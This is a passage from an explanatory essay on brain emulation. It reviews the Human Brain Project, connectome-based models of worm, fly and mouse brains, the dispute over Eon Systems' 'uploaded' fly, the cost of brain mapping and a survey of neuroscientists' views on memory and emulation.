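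The signatories objected to a particular plan and to the way Markram ran it, but the letter does not call brain simulation impossible. They included Moritz Helmstaedter and Winfried Denk, two leaders in mapping neural wiring, and Denk was optimistic about uploading. Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who won a Nobel Prize three months later, also signed. Zachary Mainen, one of the organisers, said in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project* that the project did not have "a realistic plan for understanding brain function".

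Theil summarises a more basic objection from some critics, that even a successful copy of the brain would explain nothing about memory or emotion, just as copying a computer atom by atom would tell you little about its software. Sandberg and Bostrom would have accepted much of this, since they planned to copy the parts without a theory of the whole. An uploader would consider a working copy a success even if it explained nothing. But Markram had promised governments understanding and treatments, so the objection damaged his project more than it damages emulation.

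The project said it was "saddened" by the letter and invited the signatories to a scientific discussion. In September its board agreed to mediation led by Wolfgang Marquardt of the Jülich research centre in Germany. The 27 mediators came from inside and outside the project, and at least one, Peter Dayan of University College London, had signed the letter. All but two sided with the critics on nearly every point.

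The mediators' report on the Human Brain Project, published in March 2015, found that Markram and two colleagues controlled the board that distributed the money, some of which went to their own projects. Markram also sat on all the boards that were supposed to advise him. The mediators wrote that the project had raised "unrealistic expectations" and suffered a "loss of scientific credibility". They wanted fewer, achievable goals and the return of cognitive neuroscience. According to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015), they also told the directors to break the proposed simulation into smaller, better-defined parts.

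The board had already voted on 26 February to disband the three-person executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015). The board also restored the cognitive subproject, and every group, including Markram's, now had to reapply for funding every two years. By September the Human Brain Project (2015) was showing its funders a slide that read "Concentration of power reduced", and simulating a whole human brain was no longer the project's unifying purpose.

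### A piece of rat cortex built from averages

In October 2015 Markram's Blue Brain group finally published its main result, *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015). The paper describes a model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of young rat cortex, from the area that handles touch in the hind leg. The model contains about 31,000 neurons, joined by about 8 million connections made up of 37 million synapses. A human brain has almost three million times as many neurons.

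The researchers began by recording from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of brain from two-week-old rats. Only 2,052 took the stain well enough to classify, and the researchers sorted these and others known from the literature into 55 types by shape. They also tested how cells respond to an electric current and found 11 electrical types. Combining shape with electrical behaviour gave 207 kinds of neuron. They traced about 1,000 cells in three dimensions, repaired branches that the slicing had cut off, and used software to produce extra versions with slightly different branch lengths and angles.

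They then counted cells in tissue from six animals to find how many neurons each layer of cortex should contain. A program gave every model neuron a random position within its layer and picked its shape at random from those that best suited the position.

The program had to infer which of these neurons were connected, because most of them came from different rats and nobody had observed their connections. It found about 640 million places where one cell's axon came close enough to another's dendrite to form a synapse, and kept roughly one in seventeen. First it deleted some contacts at random, then it disconnected pairs of cells that touched in too few places, and finally it disconnected more pairs at random until the spacing of synapses and the chance of a connection matched experimental measurements.

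Synapse strengths needed even more guesswork. The 55 shapes allowed 1,941 plausible kinds of connection. The team set the strengths of nine from measurements and gave the rest the average for a broad class, such as one excitatory cell acting on another. For ten kinds whose measurements the team had not used, the model's values correlated with the measured ones at 0.6, a fair match that leaves a lot unexplained.

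The model reproduced several kinds of activity that nobody had built into it. When the calcium around the cells was at the level experimenters usually use for brain slices, the neurons fired together in slow bursts, about one a second. With less calcium, they fired irregularly. The team then tested real slices with electrodes and found the same change. A simulated touch to a whisker produced a mixture of responses much like those recorded in anaesthetised rats, except that fewer cells reduced their firing. Some model neurons fired in step with the others and some fired independently, as in living animals, and groups of three neurons repeated precisely timed patterns.

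Markram and colleagues stress that they did not adjust the model to fit these recordings. The cells' parameters stayed fixed, but the model matched recordings from living animals only when they ran it close to the point where it switches between bursting and irregular firing. They reached that point by setting the calcium concentration to about 1.25 millimoles per litre, whereas experimenters usually report 0.9 to 1.1 in living brains.

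### Why this is not a copy of a rat

The team built 42 versions of the circuit, seven from each of six sets of measurements. Five sets came from individual animals and one was an average. The seven versions from one set had different wiring because the random choices came out differently, but they behaved in nearly the same way.

Seven different wirings produced almost the same activity, which suggests that the results don't depend on accidents of wiring. That is reassuring for anyone studying cortex in general, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to copy an individual, because matching the activity can't show that a model has the right wiring for a particular rat. What a rat has learned probably depends on the details that the program set at random. Even the versions based on one animal took only layer thicknesses and cell densities from it.

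The model also left out glia, neuromodulation and plasticity, so it could not learn. It fails Zanichelli and colleagues' later test for a minimal brain emulation on both wiring and coverage. But it is a detailed model of typical tissue, with cells and synapses that behave roughly as real ones do, and not just a simulation that fits outputs.

The work helps the case for uploading in one respect. Hayworth's plan for reading a scan depends on a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, and Markram's group partly succeeded in compiling one for a small piece of cortex. Models built from complete connectomes provide the wiring instead of this catalogue.

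Larger versions have the same limitation. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* (2024) uses a later model with 211,712 neurons, but the cells still lack most of their synapses because the axons that would form them come from parts of the brain outside the model. The researchers make up for this by injecting random current into every cell.

### What the money bought

The Human Brain Project received €607 million of the promised €1 billion, according to *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a 2023 retrospective in *Scientific American* first published in *Nature*. The EU paid €406 million of this. Theil had found in 2015 that few member states had committed the money expected from them, and Research Professional News reported that the mediators also noted that national agencies were reluctant.

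The Human Brain Project employed or funded more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions, who produced over 3,000 publications. They made a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 brain regions and built EBRAINS, an online collection of data and software that other scientists use. They also modeled part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses, but none of this work is a cell-by-cell simulation of a human brain.

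The best-known medical work uses what the project calls digital twins. Viktor Jirsa of Aix-Marseille University and his colleagues fit a model to scans of a patient with epilepsy and use it to estimate where the seizures start, so that surgeons know what to remove. A trial in 11 French hospitals recruited 356 people. Unlike the rat cortex model, these models represent particular people, but they simulate the average activity of whole populations of neurons, so they don't capture an individual's memories. The project's more detailed models don't represent particular people, and an upload would need to be both detailed and specific to one person.

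The Blue Brain Project closed at the end of 2024. By then its aim had shrunk from a human brain to a mouse brain, and the project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* defines the mission as overcoming most of the obstacles to building model mouse brains semi-automatically. According to the project's *Press Resources*, its final model has 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses, though it simplifies less-studied regions. The project's home page speaks of "biologically faithful digital copies of the brain", but its closing statement says the models "are not exact digital twins of a specific brain". A model of this size is still a considerable achievement, and a nonprofit foundation now offers the software to other laboratories.

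Computing power was probably not the main obstacle. Schons (2025) reports in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that researchers have run a basic human-scale brain model on about 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of real speed. They did this without knowing how any human brain is wired.

### How colleagues judged it

Simulation did become more respectable. In *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, a review commissioned by the European Commission, Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) credit the project with creating a new field of "digital neuroscience" and bringing brain models closer to the clinic. Some enthusiasm was to be expected in a commissioned review, but the Commission also gave EBRAINS another €38 million. Research on the rat cortex model continues to appear in good journals, including Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026), *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro-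 and mesocircuitry*, which *eLife* published in January 2026 with Markram among its many authors.

The Human Brain Project also did damage. Pipa and colleagues say that the early quarrels "continue to cause a partial polarization in the field". Jorge Mejias of the University of Amsterdam, who joined the project in 2019, said that the scepticism "kept dragging a little bit". The Cambridge neuroscientist Timothy O'Leary, who was not involved, said "We don't want to do another HBP as it was in the beginning." Yves Frégnac, a member of the project and one of its harshest critics, feared that disappointed funders would abandon neuroscience, as they had abandoned artificial intelligence in an "AI winter".

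These remarks are about large projects and simulation in general, and none mentions uploading. The best evidence that the failure harmed emulation comes from people who work on it. Schons opens his guide by noting that sceptics point to Blue Brain as a reason to doubt the field, and answers that researchers now have far better data. This is weaker evidence than a survey, because he is describing an objection he expects to meet, but he has every reason to know what potential funders say.

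Uploading would require a model of every neuron in the brain, but most neuroscientists don't need one that large, and some saw little use for it even if it worked. Anne Churchland, then at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, said in Futurism's *Oversold Science* that she could do her work with models of hundreds of thousands of neurons, and that it wasn't clear "what it would buy me if I had 70 billion".

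O'Leary doubted that the Human Brain Project would have got its money "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal attached to it". If so, the promise that brought in the money also led the project to lose its credibility. The American BRAIN Initiative, which began in the same year, faced similar scepticism but responded by holding public workshops and letting many teams compete to build tools. It avoided such a revolt and now pays for much of the brain mapping that emulation needs.

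This history is evidence against the simplest money explanation, that emulation lacked only a large budget. Governments spent hundreds of millions of euros on brain models, and emulation gained little standing from it, but most of the money did not go to recording and mapping the same brains. The Human Brain Project cost several times the $100 million that Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a small animal's brain would take, yet no one could have bought that emulation in 2013. Expansion microscopy and Google's proofreading program, which make mapping cheaper, came later. A shortage of money may well have slowed the development of such tools, which is a better argument for the uploaders than the size of Markram's budget.

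## What models of worm, fly and mouse brains have shown

The Blue Brain group had to guess most of the wiring in its piece of rat cortex. Researchers who study the roundworm or the fruit fly no longer have to, because biologists have mapped the whole nervous system of both animals. With models built on these maps, researchers can test directly how much of an animal's behaviour its wiring explains. The best models predict simple reflexes, such as a fly's response to sugar, surprisingly well. None has yet reproduced anything a particular animal learned.

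### The worm

John White and his colleagues spent 15 years on the worm's wiring diagram, which they published in 1986. It covers about 300 neurons, 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are pores that let current pass directly from one cell into the next. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that White's team pieced the diagram together from three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male, so no single worm had this nervous system. Biologists have since mapped about ten worms individually. As many as 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two animals of the same age.

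Sceptics often point out that nobody has produced a worm emulation that specialists accept, even though the worm has only about 300 neurons. The main reason is that, for much of its nervous system, nobody has measured how strongly one cell excites or inhibits another, how quickly the effect rises and fades, or which currents flow through each cell's membrane. Modellers could work some of this out from recordings of the living animal, but the best recordings cover only about half of the neurons. The worm is hard to film because, as Schons writes for Asimov Press, its head swings nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls, and its body bends into shapes no current software can follow.

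OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, estimated some of the worm's ion channels from related channels in other species, because experimenters had measured only a small subset of them. The simulated worm can crawl, but signals run only from its neurons to its body, so it can't steer by what it senses. It also doesn't learn.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does send signals back. It models 136 of the neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does, and it struggles to move forward if the researchers delete its synapses or gap junctions. But the team checked only five neurons against electrical recordings and inferred the settings of the rest from the groups they belong to. The team then adjusted the connections until the network's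 activity resembled recordings from real worms. The wiring matters in this model, but the worm's behaviour also depends heavily on this fitting, so the model's success doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the behaviour from the wiring map.

In 2023 Randi and colleagues tested the map more directly by activating neurons in the worm's head with light and recording how the others responded, across 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict, because neurons also signal to one another through neuropeptides. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues no simulation of the worm includes them. Hendricks was therefore right in 2015 that synapses alone would not be enough, at least for worms. A fuller map might still be enough, and modellers could add to the wiring the 461 pairs of neuropeptides and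 receptors that biologists have now matched.

Other researchers have tried modelling worm brains without using the wiring. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could forecast a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Their error shrank steadily as they added data, at a rate that implies they would need about 8,400 worms to forecast two minutes of activity. Even then, the model would simulate worms in general rather than a particular worm.

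### The zebrafish

Larval zebrafish have about 100,000 neurons and are transparent, so researchers can use a microscope to record activity across most of the brain in a living fish. The Harvard, Janelia and Google team recorded more than 70,000 neurons in its fish for about two hours while the fish responded to moving patterns, flashes and other images. In March 2025 the team released the recordings as ZAPBench, a public test of how well models can forecast brain activity, and it expected to finish the wiring diagram in 2026.

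The first forecasting models had to work without a map of the brain's wiring. One of them learned directly from video of the brain and predicted the next moment better than the more distant future. Adding training data from two other fish did not improve its forecasts, though a single attempt is weak evidence about how far brain activity carries over from one animal to another. The recordings also contain only about one image a second, roughly a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest neurons in the fish.

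A smaller study offers better evidence for the value of wiring. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in the part of the zebrafish brainstem that controls where the eyes point. They built a simple model in which the strength of a connection depended only on its share of the receiving cell's synapses. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position. But the recordings used to check it came from 20 other fish, so the model captured something zebrafish have in common, while an upload would have to capture what makes one fish different from the rest.

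### The fly model and its 91 per cent

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. The proofreading took 33 person-years, or less than half an hour per neuron. When researchers traced the first 120 neurons in the same images in 2018, each took more than 11 hours.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a slightly earlier version of this map, with 127,400 neurons, into a working model. They used one of the simplest kinds of spiking neuron, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It has a voltage v, which rests at −52 millivolts and drifts back there when nothing else is happening, and an input g, which pushes the voltage up or down and soon fades:

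dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

V_rest is the resting voltage, T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, its voltage returns to V_rest, and it does not respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds. Its spike reaches the cells it connects to 1.8 milliseconds later and changes each one's g by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between them. By these equations, a single spike would need to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. Most neurons therefore fire only when several spikes arrive close together.

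To decide which neurons excite others and which inhibit them, the team used a program that predicts from the microscope images which transmitter each synapse releases. They modeled a neuron as inhibitory if most of its synapses appeared to release GABA or glutamate, and all other neurons as excitatory, including the 7% or so that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine.

The team tuned only one number, the 0.275 millivolts. They chose it so that strong activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would make MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 is a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the tube a fly eats with. Everything else in the model came from the map, the transmitter predictions, and earlier measurements and models of flies.

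The team then stimulated taste neurons in the model and compared the results with those from real flies. Stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every run. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one run out of 100, so the result depended on the actual wiring. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and make a fly extend its proboscis. All ten responded in the model, and eight activated MN9.

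In the largest test, the researchers bred flies in which light switched on one chosen type of neuron, and did this for 106 types. The model had to predict which ones would make the fly lift its proboscis:

| | Flies lifted the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted they would | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted they would not | 4 | 91 |

The model also made predictions that surprised biologists. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to food. In the model, these neurons inhibited feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from eating something very sweet, and experiments on real flies confirmed both predictions. In another test, two groups of touch neurons on the antennae had similar numbers of synapses, 103 and 78, with a neuron that triggers grooming. Recordings from flies confirmed the model's prediction that only the first group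 would activate this neuron strongly, which a researcher would probably have got wrong by counting synapses alone.

Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of the 164 predictions they could test matched the experiments. This includes the 106 types of neuron in the table, where the model was right 101 times. Most of these types have no effect on the proboscis, so a model that always predicted no effect would have been right 92 times, or 87% of the time. They recognise the problem and also give a figure that leaves out this test: 84%, or about 49 of the remaining 58 predictions. The lower figure is the fairer summary, and it is still impressive for a model with one tuned number.

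The figures describe yes-or-no predictions about two circuits, one for feeding and one for cleaning the antennae. They don't cover most of what a fly does. Even when the simulated sugar signal was very strong, only 455 of the 127,400 neurons (under 0.4%) became active. Shiu and colleagues also warn that the model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

Several of the model's mistakes have known causes. Its neurons are silent unless stimulated, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect, so its predictions are wrong for circuits that work by releasing a cell from constant inhibition. It also failed on a neuron called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides. The team assumed that glutamate inhibits neurons, but in flies it can also excite them. When they made the model's glutamate neurons excitatory, it no longer predicted that bitter tastes suppress feeding, so part of its success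 depends on an assumption that happened to suit these circuits.

Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result for vision by training a model based on the fly's wiring to do a task. They modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system and adjusted 734 parameters until the network could detect motion in film clips. Many of the model's neurons then responded as their counterparts do in real flies, although the team had not used recordings from flies in training. The model stopped working well when the researchers gave connections the wrong signs (excitatory or inhibitory).

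### A fly brain in a simulated body

Philip Shiu later became head of engineering at Eon Systems. In March 2026 the company released a video of a virtual fly walking towards slices of banana. The fly stops to clean its antennae when dust builds up on them, walks on and starts to eat, while dots in the shape of a brain flicker beside it. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

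Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. If the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, a program activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The program then converts the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, into instructions such as "go forward", "turn" or "groom". Controllers trained beforehand to imitate real flies carry out the instructions by moving the body's 87 joints, and the movement changes what the fly senses next. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons. Eon's engineers used only a few, and chose by hand how strongly each one should affect the body.

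The brain model therefore doesn't control the legs. In a real fly, thousands of neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, turn a command to walk into steps, but Eon's model has no nerve cord. The visual neurons that flicker in the video have little effect on what the fly does, and Eon calls them "decorative". The Preserving Hope blog post *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if a three-line script replaced the brain model. The script would make the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk.

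In the preprint *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body. They trained a network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, using reinforcement learning, which improves a program by rewarding better attempts. The fly walked. One reviewer called this a "reduction-to-triviality exercise". The worm's brain has no information about six legs, so the training must have supplied it.

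The comparison isn't exact. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon also used reinforcement learning to join its pieces, but Eon's own account describes imitation-trained controllers and links set by hand. Either way, good walking is not evidence that the brain model is right. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia told the magazine that Eon had not published enough detail to show whether its model did better than a random network. Eon could test this by shuffling the connections and seeing what changes, as Shiu and colleagues did with the brain model alone. If the simulated fly no longer groomed at the right moments, that would show that the wiring was responsible for choosing the behaviour, though not for carrying it out.

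Shiu told The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Eon Systems states that the work doesn't prove that structure alone can produce everything a fly does. Those caveats reached far fewer people than the video. Hayworth, who advises the company, said publicly that he had told it not to claim an upload without "damn good evidence", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* Carboncopies, the foundation that Randal Koene works for, objected too. Its article *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* warns of "Science by Press Release" and asks the field to agree on tests before anyone makes such claims. Andregg defended the claim by saying that there are different levels of uploading. Preserving Hope points out that, by that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in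 2024, before it had a body.

The percentages took on different meanings as the story spread. Eon's announcement, as Human Progress published it, says that the earlier brain model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". That figure probably comes from the test of 106 types of neuron, since 101 out of 106 is 95%. Gizmodo then reported that the virtual neurons' firing matched a real fly's with 95% accuracy, though Shiu and colleagues had said the model was unlikely to get this right. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) gives 91% as the accuracy with which the simulated body walks and grooms. The 2024 model had no body, and its 164 predictions covered feeding and grooming circuits, one neuron or one taste at a time. No one has published an accuracy figure for the embodied fly.

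The virtual fly also can't learn, because its connections have fixed strengths. Real flies remember being rejected by a mate and losing a fight. The mapped brain contained memory traces when researchers preserved it, and the map may include some of them, but nobody has shown which ones.

Janelia's map of the male fly's nervous system, produced with help from Google, will make one of these problems easier to study. It covers about 166,700 neurons, including those in the nerve cord, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). A model built from it could send the brain's commands through the fly's own walking circuits instead of a trained controller. Its builders would still have to guess how the motor neurons drive the muscles. Andregg explained Eon's shortcuts the same way, saying that the scans covered the brain but not the body.

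### A cubic millimetre of mouse

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly's, and no one has mapped a whole one. The largest mapped piece comes from MICrONS, a US government programme that published its main results in 2025. The researchers showed a mouse videos and recorded about 75,000 neurons in its visual cortex, in 14 sessions of 80 minutes over six days. They then cut up and imaged a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, which contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People have proofread the reconstructions of only a small fraction of the neurons.

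The recordings made it possible to build a "digital twin" of the visual cortex. Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial neural network on recordings from several mice watching videos, and it could then predict how individual neurons would respond to new videos. The network needed only a little extra data to adapt to a new mouse, and it also predicted responses to moving dots and other artificial patterns. When the team applied it to the MICrONS mouse, what the network had learned about each neuron's responses helped to predict the neuron's anatomical type and which cells it connected to.

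The last result is the most important for uploading because it shows that structure and activity are closely related in a mammal's brain. But it came from predicting wiring from activity. An uploader with a dead brain would need to do the reverse, which is harder because many different settings of a model can be consistent with the same wiring. The digital twin is also a simulation rather than an emulation, because its internal connections came from training on activity. It predicts the activity of part of the visual cortex while a mouse watches a screen, but not what the mouse will do next or what it remembers.

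Models that use realistic anatomy cover only parts of the mouse brain, such as a column of about 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex. To extend these models, researchers would need many more maps, and mapping would have to become much cheaper.

### What a whole map would cost

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen more than a hundredfold since the first worm diagram, but a mouse brain has so many neurons that mapping all of them would still be very expensive. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that proofreading a mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 for each of its 70 million neurons. Imaging the brain would cost far less, but it would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and require about 500 petabytes of storage.

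Even that estimate may have been too low for the methods of the time. Schons puts the current cost of proofreading a rodent neuron at about $1,000, because it can take 40 hours or more to check one. The totals change enormously with the price:

| Brain | Neurons | Cost per neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | 300 | $16,500 | $5 million |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | $100 | $10 million |
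| Mouse, Wellcome's estimate for proofreading | 70 million | $100 to $300 | $7 billion to $21 billion |
| Mouse, proofreading at $1,000 | 70 million | $1,000 | $70 billion |
| Human, at the small-animal price | 86 billion | $100 | $8.6 trillion |
| Human, at Schons's target price | 86 billion | $0.01 | $860 million |

PATHFINDER's 80-fold saving would cut Wellcome's cost range to roughly $90 million to $260 million. This explains how Schons can forecast a mouse map for $100 million, though elsewhere in his essay he expects the first one to cost hundreds of millions. The same saving would cut the cost of mapping a human brain from $8.6 trillion to about $110 billion, close to Schons's rough figure of $100 billion. The $110 billion estimate still assumes the small-animal price.

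Researchers could learn a great deal from one map of a human brain, but uploading would need a new map for every person. Schons expects later human maps to cost tens of billions of dollars each, because the microscopes would already be paid for but the slicing, storage and computing would not. At that price, only a few of the richest people in the world could afford uploading. For a map to cost $250,000, which is what Nectome charges to preserve a brain, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about $0.000003, roughly one 30-millionth of the current cost for a fly.

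### An experiment that would settle it

None of these results shows whether a brain map contains what an individual animal learned, but a fairly small experiment could answer that question. Brain maps are now cheap enough to run Sandberg and Bostrom's test, which checks whether an emulation retains what an animal was trained to do, on enough animals to rule out chance.

Suppose researchers train 20 flies to avoid one of two smells, chosen for each fly by coin toss, then preserve and map their brains. A second team, which doesn't know the results of the tosses, builds a model of each brain, using only rules and measurements from other flies, and presents both smells to it. If the maps hold the memories, each model should avoid the smell its fly learned to avoid. Guessing would get all 20 right about once in a million tries. Schons expects further fly maps to cost a few hundred thousand dollars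 each once software does most of the proofreading, so all 20 might cost $2 million to $6 million.

A program that could identify the right smell from each scan would answer Hendricks's doubt about whether learning leaves a visible trace. An emulation would also have to act on that memory correctly when it runs.

A similar test would be easier to run because the flies would need no training. Flies with identical genes still differ in habits that last for days, such as a tendency to turn left or right. Researchers could record the habits of 20 flies, map their brains, and check whether a model of each brain turns the way its own fly did. This would test whether wiring captures individual character as well as memory. It would also be fairer to today's models, which can't learn but might still reproduce a habit from the map.

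Failure would be harder to interpret, because advocates could always say that the scan needed more detail. The two sides could deal with this by agreeing beforehand on a series of scans. If ordinary electron microscopy failed, the researchers would repeat the experiment on brains with receptors and neuropeptides also labelled. If the labelled maps succeeded, Hendricks would have been right about wiring, and brain preservation companies would have to show that their methods keep the same molecules in place. If those maps failed as well, even though the living flies had clearly remembered, the case for recovering a person's memories from preserved tissue would be seriously weakened, because a dislike of one smell is about the simplest thing a brain can learn.

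## What neuroscientists now say when asked

Nobody has run that experiment on trained flies, so whether a preserved brain still holds its owner's memories remains a matter of judgement. Until recently, the only judgements on record came from scientists who volunteered them, as Hendricks and Miller did in 2015. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, a neuroscientist at Monash University in Australia, gives public talks in favour of brain preservation, and someone in the audience always asks what his colleagues think. In 2024 he and two co-authors tried to find out. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports the results of what they call the first formal survey of neuroscientists' beliefs about the physical basis of long-term memory.

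### Who answered

The researchers wrote to two groups. The first had published on the physical traces of memory, and the researchers found them mainly by searching a database of papers. In this group, 33 people replied from 273 working email addresses (12.1%). The second had presented work between 2022 and 2024 at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. In that group, 279 people replied from 3,830 working addresses (7.3%). The memory experts could earn a $75 gift card for about 20 minutes' work, and the conference group $20. The team first offered a tenth of the conference group no payment, but got far fewer replies and decided to pay everyone.

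Invitees were told only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory. Preserved brains and emulation came up later, so the topic can't have attracted many enthusiasts for living forever. The choice of conference probably matters more, because COSYNE draws people who build mathematical models of brains, and they may find running a brain on a computer a more natural idea than a clinician or an anatomist would. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues suggest repeating the survey at larger and more varied meetings.

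### What a scan would have to show

About 70.5% of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, "rather than in molecular or subcellular details". This is a large majority but falls short of the "clear consensus" that neuroscientists had announced in 2016. The question's wording may have raised the figure a little, since the view was presented as one held by some neuroscientists, with a paper cited for it and no rival view offered.

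The respondents were then asked which features a scan would have to capture for anyone to extract a memory from it. Most thought it would need the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. So a typical respondent seems to believe that memory depends mainly on synapses, but that knowing the synapses' shapes would not be enough to read a memory. This is closer to what Hendricks said in 2015 than one would guess from the 70.5% figure. Neuroscientists also still disagree about how brains store memories, and The Transmitter reports a "conceptual chasm" between the molecular side of that dispute and the study of how brains represent information.

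Another question asked whether someone could in principle read out a specific memory, such as the route through a maze, from a complete snapshot of an animal's brain, including its molecules, given all the science needed to interpret it. Of the respondents, 45.6% agreed and 32.1% disagreed. They could pick several answers when asked what else might be necessary, and 46.5% chose recordings of changing brain activity, 43.0% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states, and 37.0% chose its sensory input and movements. Only 5.2% chose quantum-level properties, the kind Penrose thinks are essential, and another 5.2% thought the question was fundamentally flawed.

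The number who disagreed is surprising, because memories survive operations that stop all brain activity. Perhaps respondents were distinguishing between storing a memory and reading it. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare their questions to asking engineers whether they could recover data from a hard drive that is switched off. The data is on the disk, but an engineer who didn't know the file format would see only a pattern of magnetised spots. An emulation would avoid this problem, because it could run without anybody decoding its memories.

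### Two groups and a median

Respondents next considered brains successfully preserved by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, the method behind Nectome. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that such a brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. But the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, and a statistical test supported the presence of two peaks. The median falls between a sceptical group and an optimistic one, so few respondents gave an estimate close to it.

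The team then described a scenario close to Hayworth's plan, in which researchers have a detailed map of one animal's brain and recordings of every type of brain cell from other members of its species. Respondents gave these researchers a median 40% chance of being able, in theory, to build an emulation with the original animal's long-term memories. The median rose to 62% if the researchers had also recorded the animal's own cells. The 22-point gap roughly measures how much respondents thought would be missing from a brain that nobody had recorded in life, such as those now in storage.

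Emulating all of an animal's memories should take much more information than decoding a few of them, yet the median answers were almost identical. Respondents may have thought that running a memory is easier than decoding one, as it is with a hard drive. They may also have given similar guesses because the questions sounded alike. In the comments, some called their answers "wild speculation".

Answers about decoding did not differ clearly by expertise or research method. The memory experts' median was 30% and the conference group's was 50%, but there were so few experts that the gap could be due to chance. The authors suggest that Shiu's fly model may have encouraged optimism. The conference group received invitations on 3 October 2024, the date of the *Nature* issue that included the model, while the memory experts had replied by 20 September. The timing might explain some of the gap, but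 so might the experts' greater knowledge of memory.

Younger respondents were somewhat more optimistic than older ones. If each generation keeps its views, neuroscientists as a group will become more optimistic as the older ones retire, but not if people become more sceptical as they age. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Dates for the worm, the mouse and the human

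For each of three species, respondents also gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member. The table shows the median answers.

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The later dates are less exact than they look, because respondents chose from a list that offered only 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never" after 2095. Even so, the typical respondent's dates are far earlier than Miller's estimate of thousands or millions of years, and far later than those of Schons, who expects a mouse in the 2030s and a human in the late 2040s. The typical respondent's date for the worm is 59 years after White's wiring diagram.

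Only 10.3% of the neuroscientists who answered the survey put the chance that anyone would ever emulate a human brain below one in ten. Nicolelis, who says it is impossible, therefore seems to be in a small minority, at least among neuroscientists who answer surveys. At least half of respondents were 90% confident that a human brain would be emulated by 2200. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* wrongly reported that neuroscientists give a 40% probability to emulating a human brain one day. The 40% was for rebuilding a particular animal's memories from its preserved brain, without recordings made during its life.

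The two sets of answers are still hard to reconcile. The typical respondent gave only a 62% chance that an emulation could be built from a full map and recordings of the same brain, yet seemed almost certain that somebody would build one within two centuries. The answers would be consistent if future researchers had better methods than the ones in the question, but it seems at least as likely that people answered each question without checking it against the other.

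### How comfortable they were with the subject

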